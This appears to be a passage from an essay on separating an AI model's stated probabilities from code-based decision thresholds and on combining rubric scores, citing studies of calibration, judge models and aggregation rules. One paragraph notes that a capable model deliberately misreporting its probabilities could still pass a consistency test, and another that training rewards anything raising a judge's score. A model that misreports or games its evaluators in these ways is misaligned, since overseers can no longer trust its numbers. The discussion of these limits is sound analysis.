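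A fitted threshold fails when the stated probabilities rank cases poorly, or when the link between those probabilities and outcomes changes. A new version of the model or a different mix of patients could change that link, so the hospital would have to review new cases and refit the threshold from time to time. The reviewed cases also need to include enough different emergencies. A threshold fitted to four stories might work poorly on others, and testing it on the same four would hide the problem. The doctors must also agree on what counts as an emergency, since a threshold fitted to the 64 clear ones would differ from one fitted to the broader set of 640.

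A distortion that varies from case to case is harder to correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. If something similar happens in triage, a stated 30% could mean 9% for simple complaints and 25% for complicated ones, and no single threshold would suit both. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in four models without reasoning, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right. Both papers concern a model's confidence in its own answers, which is not the same as the probability that a patient is ill, so they give reason to test a threshold on varied cases but don't prove that it will fail.

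Fitting the threshold also makes the rule a little harder to read. Someone who sees "30%" in the code might conclude that the hospital treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm, when it actually chose a ratio of ten to one. The hospital would need to publish that ratio and the reviewed cases along with the threshold.

### How costs change the stated probability

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately in six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as one of a 27-year-old student who has failed every first-year course. They asked each model five times for the probability of the outcome, here that the student drops out, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new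 conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked it to state a probability again and choose an action, given the penalty for each mistake. In the student example, the penalty was 100 for offering support to a student who would have stayed and 1,000 for failing to support one who drops out.

When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Their probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points once costs appeared, adjusted for ordinary variation between repeated answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

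Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) fixed much of this. The examples used the model's own original probability and the action that followed from it, so the training taught consistency rather than facts about medicine or student behaviour. In models trained to give short answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. Models trained to write out the calculation made the fewest contradictory choices. For three of them, the rate was below 2% when the decision took a familiar form. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. A model trained without insurance-style problems, for instance, might still misapply the costs in one. On unfamiliar kinds of payoff, three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse than they had before training, when they were only prompted to work step by step.

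If the costs of each error are already in a file, code can read them directly without involving the model. That matters most for organisations that run small or older models on their own computers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four older models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could read each patient's risk about as accurately as conventional statistical classifiers predict it, and could also tell which error the prompt had called worse. But the models rarely combined the two correctly in their answers. A higher cost of misses pushed answers towards "high" and a higher cost of false alarms pushed them towards "low" in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Both were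 larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction.

Stronger models have some of the same trouble. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems, including GPT-5.5, as reviewers of software patches. Each of 360 reported bugs had one patch that passed an automated test and one that failed it. The reviewer saw a patch, a warning or all-clear from another model, and the costs of each error, then gave a probability of failure and a decision. When the cost of approving a bad patch rose from equal to the cost of rejecting a good one to ten times as high, the stated probability for the same patch moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average.

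Repeating a prompt unchanged also produced most of that movement. The costs added 4 to 7 points for three systems and an amount too small to tell from zero for DeepSeek. Even so, three of the four systems gave lower probabilities of failure on average when failures cost more, so they approved more patches when they should have been stricter. In 37 of 80 cases with an all-clear, Mistral's system gave exactly the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability, which it never did in matching cases where that number didn't appear.

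Kudum and colleagues separated the effect of the decision from the effect of the probability. Each system lost ten points for approving a bad patch and one for rejecting a good one, so rejecting everything would lose 1 point per bug. The table shows the average loss for the systems' own decisions and for code that applied the 1/11 threshold to probabilities from two prompts.

| Reviewer | Model decides | Code decides, model saw 10:1 costs | Code decides, model saw equal costs |
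|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Letting code make the decision helped only slightly, because the systems' decisions already mostly matched their probabilities (97% of the time for GPT-5.5). Nearly all of the improvement came from using probabilities the model gave before it saw the high cost. A system that shows the model the costs before asking for a probability therefore misses most of the benefit, even if code then applies the threshold.

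However, none of the figures in the last column is better than the 1 point lost by rejecting every patch, and the code approved at most 2.25% of patches. The probabilities weren't good enough to pick out patches with less than a 9% chance of failing. A fully separated version, which asked for the probability without mentioning penalties and combined it with the other model's score in code, did no better at 10:1 and approved nothing. It was useful when both errors carried the same penalty, approving 58% to 68% of patches and losing 0.69 to 0.85 points per bug.

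### Whether the numbers explain the decisions

Older experiments suggest a very wide gap between what models state and how they act. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence about future events, then had them bet on those events at market odds. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had bet perfectly on a coin toss. Better calibration was only weakly related to more consistent behaviour. But betting requires more than acting on a stated probability, and these models are now old.

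In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't require knowing how heavily a model weighs each kind of error. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. That may be chance, or the model may weigh something that its stated probability leaves out. If patients like the one it diagnosed have the disease more than 30% of the time, and patients like the other have it less often, the model's decisions contain information about the disease that its stated probability doesn't. If the probability reflected everything the model used, also knowing its decision wouldn't help predict the true diagnosis.

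Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the diagnosis in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, though usually by a small amount. It reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was larger for heart disease than for the other conditions. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the effect.

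Code that receives only the probability misses whatever else went into the model's decision, a drawback of the divided design that is easy to overlook. Designers could recover some of it by also asking for a separate yes/no answer and adding that to the formula as another input, much like the late impression in Kahneman's army interviews, but they would need to check on real outcomes that it helps.

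Yamin and colleagues point out that passing the test shows only that the model's behaviour could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who held the stated probability. It would not prove that the model reports honestly, because a sufficiently capable system that misreported on purpose could also pass.

Newer models look even more consistent. For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, with the stakes expressed as a threshold, as penalties for errors or as a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 answers about each case with a single number, which they interpret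 as the model's degree of belief.

For the most capable models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of the model's other answers combined. Weaker models were more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined closely.

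Some apparent contradictions between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions may come from how researchers ask the questions. In two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model wrote out before answering. A probability from one conversation and a decision from another can therefore disagree even if each fits the reasoning behind it. Putting the decision in code avoids that mismatch, but the code still uses one of several probabilities the model might have given. Averaging several answers would reduce this variation.

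### What code still adds

In these experiments, strong models seem to be outgrowing the problem of contradicting their own probabilities, at least on simple yes/no decisions with clearly stated costs. GPT-5.4 followed stated cost ratios closely in triage, and GPT-5.5 nearly always acted on its own probability in code review. For such models, moving the threshold into code will probably improve accuracy only a little, and could reduce it slightly where decisions draw on information missing from the probability. Keeping the costs out of the question still matters, because GPT-5.5 had the worst losses in the table despite acting on its own numbers. The case for moving decisions into code seems stronger for small models, which contradict themselves in a quarter to a half of their choices, while code never would.

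Transparency is a separate benefit that would still matter with better models. An overseer can't find out a model's cost ratio just by asking. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models what costs they would use in medical diagnosis and compared the answers with the models' decisions. Between 24% and 58% of a model's decisions matched the costs it reported, while 61% to 82% matched costs inferred from its behaviour. The models tended to exaggerate how much more they cared about misses than false alarms. Even supplying a probability in the prompt changed the costs implied by a model's decisions, mostly by making it less willing to put off a diagnosis.

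To learn the real ratio, someone has to collect hundreds of probabilities and decisions, fit a curve, and repeat the process whenever the model or its settings change. If the ratio is in code, anyone with access can read it, and the code will stop if a cost is missing. In one experiment in the October training study, half of the problems lacked at least one cost. Before training, the small models answering directly correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised that to between 85% and nearly 100%. For five of the six models, the most accurate arrangement used one fine-tuned model to check that the costs were there and another to decide, which is a step towards the divided design.

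A model's stated probability may reflect the consequences of a decision even when the prompt leaves them out. The triage question asked how likely it was that the patient "genuinely" needed emergency care, which is partly a judgment about how much risk justifies a trip to hospital. Physicians were unsure about 384 of the 960 original cases for much the same reason. A model that answers 40% may already be weighing the danger of waiting against the trouble of going, and applying the published ratio would then count some of those consequences twice. Asking for the chance of a specific event, such as respiratory failure within 48 hours, would make this less likely. The hospital would then have to decide openly how large a chance justifies emergency care.

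## Does splitting a judgment into parts reduce error?

Asking for the chance of respiratory failure within 48 hours, instead of the chance that someone needs emergency care, replaces a broad question with a narrower one. Many systems that split a judgment replace the broad question with several narrow ones, partly in the hope that errors in the answers will cancel out. Whether the errors cancel depends on their type.

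In the city's grant scheme, the model's scores might contain random noise, such as 70 for feasibility on Monday and 80 for the same application on Tuesday. They might also contain a shared bias, such as ten extra points on every attribute for every confidently written application. And the council might have left something important off its list, such as whether the applicant has ever finished a project, in which case even perfect scores would add up to the wrong total.

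Splitting a judgment into parts can reduce random noise considerably, but it doesn't reduce a shared bias. It can also make omissions worse, because someone giving an overall verdict can consider things that nobody listed. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, warn that an estimate can change significantly depending on how finely people split it and how they recombine the parts.

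### How the errors add up

When code adds up weighted scores, it also adds up their weighted errors. Let wᵢ be the weight on score *i*, σᵢ the standard deviation of its random error, and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between the errors in scores *i* and *j*. The variance of the error in the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the second sum counts each pair of scores once. The first sum is the noise each score contributes by itself, and the second is the extra noise from errors that move together. If the weights add up to 1, all the scores are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, this simplifies to

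σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σ wᵢ²]

A total might combine five scores, each weighted 0.2 and each with an error of standard deviation 10. The squared weights add up to 0.2, so if the errors are independent, the total's error has a variance of 100 × 0.2 = 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, less than half that of a single score. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance is 100 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.7. Adding more criteria then helps little, since even a thousand equally weighted scores would leave a standard deviation of about 7.1. The halo effect makes such correlations likely.

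A bias common to all the scores passes straight into the total, however many scores there are and whatever the weights.

The next table gives the chance of a wrong decision when the funding line is 60 and the random errors follow a bell curve. In the last column, the scores have independent noise but are all 5 points too high.

| Correct total | One overall score, error 10 | Five scores, independent errors | Five scores, errors correlated at 0.5 | Five scores, independent errors, all 5 points too high |
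|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (refuse) | 16% | 1% | 10% | 13% |
| 57 (refuse) | 38% | 25% | 35% | 67% |
| 63 (fund) | 38% | 25% | 35% | 4% |

Splitting nearly eliminates mistakes on applications well below the line, provided the errors are independent. It helps less close to the line, and hardly at all when the errors are correlated. With splitting, the biased judge funds two thirds of the applications that deserve a score of 57. It would fund 58% of them using a single overall score with the same bias and an error of 10. Splitting makes these decisions worse because it reduces the noise but leaves the bias, so the judge makes the same mistake more often.

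These figures assume that each narrow question is as hard to answer as the broad one. If the narrow questions are harder, splitting can lose its advantage. When errors are independent, five scores beat one overall score with an error of 10 as long as each has an error below about 22. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit drops to about 13, and with perfectly correlated errors every part would have to be easier to judge than the whole.

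### What happened when people split their judgments

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer applied the same reasoning to probabilities in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) and derived a formula for how the random error of a split estimate depends on its parts. A common way to split a probability is to use a related event. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant will sign a lease, an 80% chance that the project finishes on time if the applicant signs, and a 40% chance if not. The overall chance of finishing on time is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%.

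If each of the three answers has an independent error of 10 percentage points, the result has an error of about 8, which is better than a direct estimate with an error of 10. But if the last two chances were 90% and 10%, the error would be about 11. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on the lease, so asking about the lease would be close to asking the original question, and the other two answers would add their own errors.

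*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that tested this kind of split with graduate business students, who answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Their split estimates were more accurate than their direct ones, and more consistent when they repeated the questionnaire.

The results for scoring options are less clear. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) had people evaluate six imaginary jobs in two sessions two weeks apart, using four levels of detail that ranged from one overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes. Cho had calculated that more detail would usually reduce the variation in the totals, with each further split helping less than the one before. As predicted, the scores changed less between sessions when people rated more attributes.

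However, finer splitting didn't clearly improve the correlation between the two sessions. A person's total for a given job became steadier, but their ranking of the jobs may not have. One possible reason is that averaging many ratings also pulls the totals closer together, so smaller errors can still change the order. But with only six jobs per person, the correlations were imprecise, and a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. For a city that funds the ten best applications, the order matters more than how much each total moves.

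Cho also describes a conflict between making attributes specific enough for people to judge and keeping the list short enough to manage. The usual advice was to stop splitting when the attributes became easy to assess, which left the decision largely to the analyst's intuition. Edwards, who designed the machines for weighing evidence, suggested that eight attributes were plenty and fifteen too many.

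Splitting can also make estimates much less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers then multiplied together. The table shows the typical error for six of the quantities as a ratio, so 2 means the estimate was double or half the correct figure.

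| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

People had little idea how many car accidents happen in a country of that size, but they could estimate the parts fairly well. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people's guesses about each part varied as widely as their direct guesses, and multiplication compounded the errors. Two factors that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. The losses from splitting the *TV Guide* and bank failure questions could be due to chance, but the loss on immigrants is too large for that.

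MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help with very large and unfamiliar numbers. In their experiment, it reduced the error for five of the six large quantities but increased it for three of the four small ones. The experiment tested only ten quantities, and each result also depends on how the researchers chose to divide that quantity. Their reanalysis of earlier studies showed a similar pattern. In one study, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 for six large, uncertain quantities but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller, more familiar ones.

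A score between 0 and 100 can't be wrong by a factor of 90, so the largest gains from splitting won't carry over to rubrics, but the condition for those gains probably will. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. This condition is stricter than necessary for a weighted sum with independent errors, but it seems a sensible default when nobody knows how strongly the errors correlate. The review also recommends getting several estimates and trying more than one way of dividing the problem.

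### Are single criteria easier for a judge model?

"Does the budget include staff costs?" should be easier for a judge model (a language model that scores something against criteria) to answer than "Is this a good application?" *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) relies on this. A model worked out rules from examples of answers that people or other models had preferred. A small judge model then said whether a new answer satisfied each rule, and code calculated the share of rules satisfied. Wang and Xiong argue that a yes/no question leaves the judge less room for error than a graded score.

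To check how repeatable the answers were, Wang and Xiong asked the judge the same questions 100 times for each of 36 responses, on a setting that lets its output vary. On average, 83.6% of its answers matched its majority answer under one set of rules and 82.5% under the other. Wang and Xiong consider this highly consistent, although the lowest possible figure is 50% and about one answer in six differed from the majority.

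That is a lot of noise for a short rubric. A yes/no answer that flips one time in six has a standard deviation of about 37 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the flips are independent, averaging five such answers reduces the error to about 17 points, and averaging around 25 reduces it to 7. The judge was Llama-3-8B, a small, old model, and current models are probably more consistent. Developers can also ask each question several times and average the answers, which reduces the noise but not the bias.

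The flips may not be independent either. When Wang and Xiong used the rules for training, they told the judge to say yes to each rule only if the answer was also concise. A judge that misread an answer as long-winded would therefore tend to mark it down on every rule. Designers who repeat an instruction in every question can create correlated errors without noticing.

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked component judgments against human reviewers in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*. Their benchmark tests whether models can follow an instruction in one language about a text in another, and counts an answer as a success only if it has the right meaning, is in the right language and follows the required format. Code checked language and format, while a judge model assessed meaning in two of the three task types.

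Reviewers changed 7.3% of the component labels on 300 ordinary outputs and 18.2% on 1,022 outputs that Zhan and colleagues had selected as borderline. The final verdict changed less often, for 15.4% of the borderline outputs, because correcting one label makes no difference if the output still fails on another. These rates combine mistakes by code with mistakes by the judge model, but they suggest that even narrow, fairly mechanical questions get wrong answers quite often in difficult cases, where a decision threshold makes errors especially harmful. The team didn't ask a judge for an overall verdict on the same outputs, so the audit can't show whether the separate questions were easier.

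### One score or many, from the same list

A fairer test of the formula gives the judge the same criteria in both conditions and changes only whether the judge or the formula combines the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards* while training a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Another model wrote a rubric for each question, usually with seven or eight criteria, and a judge model scored the trained model's answers. Training then made the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

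Under explicit aggregation, the judge said yes or no to each criterion and code computed a weighted average. The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding known pitfalls. Under implicit aggregation, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This is a holistic judgment made with the criteria in view, much like the board's vote in Kahneman's protocol.

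The table shows how well the trained models did on separate tests. The medical figures are overall scores on a health benchmark, and the science figures are the share of questions answered correctly.

| Test, and the model that wrote the rubrics | Code adds up the criteria | Judge gives one score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 |
| Medicine, o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| Science, GPT-4o | 0.303 | 0.366 |
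| Science, o3-mini | 0.333 | 0.386 |

The single score did better in all four comparisons, by 7% and 21% in medicine and by about 5 or 6 percentage points in science. Results on the science test varied by up to 5 points between repeats, so the gap with o3-mini's rubrics could be partly chance. The gap with GPT-4o's rubrics is harder to attribute to chance. With those rubrics, the model trained on code-summed scores did no better than it had before training.

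At least in this setting, much of the benefit came from giving the judge a list of what to look for. When the judge gave a score from 1 to 10 without seeing any rubric, the trained model reached 0.249 in medicine. Showing the judge GPT-4o's rubrics raised that to 0.319, while having code add up the answers to o3-mini's rubrics gave only 0.256. In a separate check, judges that saw a rubric were more likely to rate the better of two answers higher, and the smallest judges gained most.

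Gunjal and colleagues think the judge did better because it could adjust the balance between criteria for each question. One of their examples suggests how this might work. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, and the rubric has seven criteria. Under the weights used in training, an answer that gets the amount wrong but meets the other six criteria would score 4.2 out of 5.2, or 81%. A judge giving one overall score can fail an answer that recommends a dangerous dose.

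That would be a fault in the weights and the use of addition, which a better formula might fix. The comparison also changed both what combined the judgments and how they were scored. The explicit method scored each criterion yes or no, whereas the implicit method allowed partial credit on a ten-point scale. Gunjal and colleagues also measured what a model learned from the scores, not how accurate the scores were. Training rewards anything that raises the score, even if the score rises only because the judge made a mistake, so a method could be worse for training but still good for choosing among applications that people have already written.

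*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an option between scoring each criterion separately and giving one score for everything. A group of criteria counts as one item, and an answer gets credit only if it meets all of them. If explaining the calculation and giving the right dose were grouped this way, an answer with the wrong dose would get no credit for its explanation.

The billing experiment tested decisions more directly, and its results were mixed. Together with the training results, they give little reason to expect a sum of narrow judgments to be more accurate by default. An organisation that wants to split judgments to improve accuracy would need to test both versions on its own cases.

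### What a written list leaves out

Even accurate answers to every question on a rubric might miss part of what people value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers miss, using 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts across seven fields and 42 prediction tasks. The judgments included which software changes maintainers accepted, which papers won prizes and which short stories readers voted for.

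For each task, the researchers built three predictors of what people would choose. The first used only measurements a program can make, such as whether a software change breaks any tests. The second also used a judge model's scores on written criteria, such as whether a proof skips steps. The third took the text itself as input and was trained on many examples of people's choices, so it could pick up qualities that no criterion described.

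They measured how often each predictor gave a higher rank to a text people had chosen than to one they hadn't, where guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. The criteria's gain over guessing (0.165) was therefore 57% of the full predictor's gain (0.292).

Written criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, except in one coding task, where they captured 72%. In humour, fiction and academic peer review they captured between 61% and 85%. In peer review, which is probably the closest of these to the city's grants, they captured 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for later citations. The criteria generally did best when experts picked a few winners and worst when many people voted.

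Longer lists didn't close the gap. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the story predictor only from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that it could never exceed 0.668. They calculated that an ideal judge model would add at most 0.031 on any task. More flexible formulas for combining the scores, including ones that let criteria interact, made no difference. For the story votes, about 85% of the gap came from a part of the full predictor's ranking that the criteria couldn't reproduce, so a longer list, a more consistent judge or a better formula would not have closed that share.

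Two people read texts that scored high on the full predictor but not on the written criteria, and they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to describe well enough for a judge model to recognise. Novelty also depends on what else has been written, so a judge that sees one text at a time has to rely on what it already knows.

The gap affected which texts ranked highest. In the peer-review data on acceptance, when the full predictor and the criteria picked different papers, reviewers had accepted the full predictor's choice about twice as often as the criteria's. In 13 of 16 tasks of this type, the full predictor picked the human favourite more often than the criteria did.

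These percentages compare written criteria with the best available predictor, which itself misses some of what people respond to. They don't measure how much of a good decision a list can capture. People's choices can also be a poor standard. Reviewers may favour fashionable subjects or familiar styles, and a council might want its rubric to ignore those preferences. Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of features such as topic, venue and year, but the full predictor's advantage could still come partly from habits that nobody would defend.

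Adding the model's overall impression as a fourth score, as in the army interviews, might close part of the gap. But an applicant who fell below the cutoff because of that score would have little to dispute, and the council couldn't say what it had decided to reward.

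## When can component scores be added together?

A council can list everything it values, get an accurate score for each item and still fund the wrong project, because some scores don't belong in a sum. Suppose a group asks the city for money to turn an empty building into a clinic. The neighbourhood badly needs one and the budget is believable, but the owner has just sold the building to a company that will demolish it. The model correctly scores the application 90 on need, 0 on feasibility and 90 on cost realism. The code computes

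0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 90 = 45 + 0 + 18 = 63

and the city funds a clinic that nobody can build.

Giving feasibility a larger weight would be a clumsy fix. With a funding line of 60, the weight would have to exceed 0.4 to ensure that any application scoring 0 on feasibility fell below the line. If the weights on need and cost realism stayed in the same proportion to each other, feasibility would then count almost as much as need in a choice between two feasible projects, which isn't what the council wanted.

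### Preferential independence

A weighted sum assumes preferential independence, which means that trade-offs among some attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) defines this condition by comparing options that are equal on all the other attributes. It holds if people's ranking of those options stays the same when the shared levels change.

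The council's preferences fail this test. It prefers the application with greater need when both have a feasibility of 80, but has no reason to prefer either when both have a feasibility of 0, since neither will help anyone.

Preferential independence can also fail when no score is near zero. Suppose one application scores 80 on need and 40 on cost realism, and another scores 60 and 80. The council might choose the needier project and help with its budget if both groups are experienced, but prefer the one with the more believable budget if both are inexperienced. No weighted sum can reproduce that pattern. The city's formula, for example, puts the needier application 2 points ahead whatever feasibility score the two share, because the feasibility terms cancel out.

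In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a result in the other direction. Suppose at least three attributes matter, preferences vary continuously, and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. Then there are functions v₁, v₂ and so on such that people prefer whichever option has the larger total

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where xᵢ is the option's level on attribute *i*. (With only two attributes, the proof needs an extra condition.) Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* made such results a standard part of decision analysis. Checking the condition takes less work than it seems to. Eight attributes form 254 groups, but it is enough to pick one attribute and check the seven pairs that include it.

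The theorem guarantees that suitable scales exist, but a model's scores from 0 to 100 may not be on them. In the city's formula, a rise in feasibility from 20 to 30 adds 3 points to the total, and so does a rise from 80 to 90. If the council cares much more about the rise from 20 to 30, the formula needs a curve that converts feasibility scores into values before the code adds the components together.

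### Stronger conditions for uncertain outcomes

The council doesn't know how a project will turn out, so it is really choosing among gambles, which preferential independence doesn't cover. The corresponding condition is utility independence, under which preferences among gambles on some attributes stay the same whatever the fixed level of the others. Ha and Haddawy, drawing on Keeney and Raiffa, describe what follows if every group of attributes meets this condition. The overall utility *u* must then be either additive,

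u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or multiplicative,

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each uᵢ is the utility of the option's level on attribute *i*, from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the overall utility of an option that is best on attribute *i* and worst on every other attribute. *K* is set so that an option that is best on every attribute gets a utility of 1.

If the kᵢ sum to 1, the additive form applies. If they sum to less than 1, *K* is positive and each attribute is worth more when the others are good, as with need and feasibility. If they sum to more than 1, *K* is negative and the attributes can partly replace each other, as two backup generators can.

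Comparing two gambles tests whether scores can be added. In the "together" gamble, a project is equally likely to score 100 on both need and feasibility or 0 on both. In the "apart" gamble, it scores 100 on one and 0 on the other, with each equally likely to get the 100. Each attribute has a 50% chance of scoring 100 in either gamble, so an additive rule must rate the gambles equally. The council would surely prefer "together", because "apart" always produces a project that is either impossible or unnecessary. Someone who needs just one of two generators to work would prefer "apart", because it guarantees that one will.

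### Multiplying the scores or adding a veto

The simplest multiplicative rule is a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

90^0.5 × 0^0.3 × 90^0.2 = 0

The clinic now gets nothing. The table compares it with the application that scored 66 at the start and with one that scores 60 on every component. It lists component scores in the order need, feasibility, cost realism.

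| Rule | First application (80, 40, 70) | Clinic (90, 0, 90) | All-round 60 (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| Weighted product | 63 | 0 | 60 |
| Multiplicative utility | 51 | 42 | 47 |
| Weighted sum, veto below 20 on feasibility | 66 | refused | 60 |

The third row uses Keeney and Raiffa's form with each kᵢ equal to half the original weight, so an application with perfect need and nothing else is worth 25 points instead of 50. That makes *K* about 5.2. The scores are lower throughout, so the council would have to lower its funding line to about 47 to keep the same standard for an all-round application. The clinic would then fail but still get 42 points, because this rule gives some credit for need even when nothing can be done about it.

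For positive scores, a weighted product ranks options exactly as a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms would. Multiplying is therefore equivalent to adding on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80. Multiplying also makes the result very sensitive to errors in scores near zero. If the model gave the clinic 5 for feasibility instead of 0, the weighted product would jump from 0 to 38, while the weighted sum would rise by only 1.5.

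With the veto, the city funds an application only if

feasibility ≥ 20 and 0.5 × need + 0.3 × feasibility + 0.2 × cost realism ≥ 60

This removes compensation below the cut-off but not above it. With a cut-off of 50, as in the earlier example, the first application would also be refused.

A veto also depends on a single score, so the other scores can't average out errors in it. If feasibility scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10, an application that deserves a 25 will score below 20 about 31% of the time. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, uses vetoes, so certain failures fail a system however well it does elsewhere. It samples the judge five times on safety and three times or once on the other dimensions that a model scores, which seems a sensible use of extra calls.

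*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) reports experiments that give some idea of how much vetoes contribute. A model wrote several answers to each task, and software picked one. For programming tasks, the software rejected any program that couldn't be parsed, imported or run, then ranked the rest by a weighted sum of logarithms. Compared with taking the model's first answer, this raised a joint score for correctness and security from 0.63 to 0.75 for one model on 25 tasks. On 50 questions about retrieved documents, another model's joint score rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Where the first answers were already good, the gain was close to zero, and in two cases the result was slightly worse.

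Most of the benefit came from combining the vetoes with a choice among several candidates. The candidates that passed the vetoes had such similar scores on everything else that the way the formula combined those scores rarely changed the winner. But with one of the code models, no candidate passed on 4 of the 25 tasks. When the software sent that model a list of the failed checks, the model fixed three of the four by adding a missing import. A city could likewise return an application that fails a veto and explain why it failed.

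Ramesh and Huang's printed formula subtracts the logarithm of each safety score, which would reward unsafe answers. Their text describes a penalty, so this is probably a misprint. A reader couldn't have caught it if a model had combined the scores internally.

### Correlated attributes

Need and feasibility interact because of what the council values. Two attributes can also be correlated because of facts about the applicants. For example, the poorest neighbourhoods may have small organisations with few staff, so that applications with high need tend to have low feasibility. However strong this correlation is, the scores can be added if a point of need is worth the same at every level of feasibility.

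Ha and Haddawy prove a version of this for gambles. With an additive utility function, a plan that is at least as good as another on every attribute is at least as good overall, whatever the correlations. With a multiplicative one, this can fail. They give an example that works for a training programme whose benefit depends on its reach multiplied by its quality, each from 0 to 1:

- Plan A has a 50% chance of perfect reach with zero quality, and a 50% chance of zero reach with perfect quality.
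- Plan B has a 25% chance of each of those outcomes, and a 50% chance of one third on both.

Plan A averages higher than Plan B on both attributes (0.50 against about 0.42), but it never benefits anyone, while Plan B has an average benefit of 1/18.

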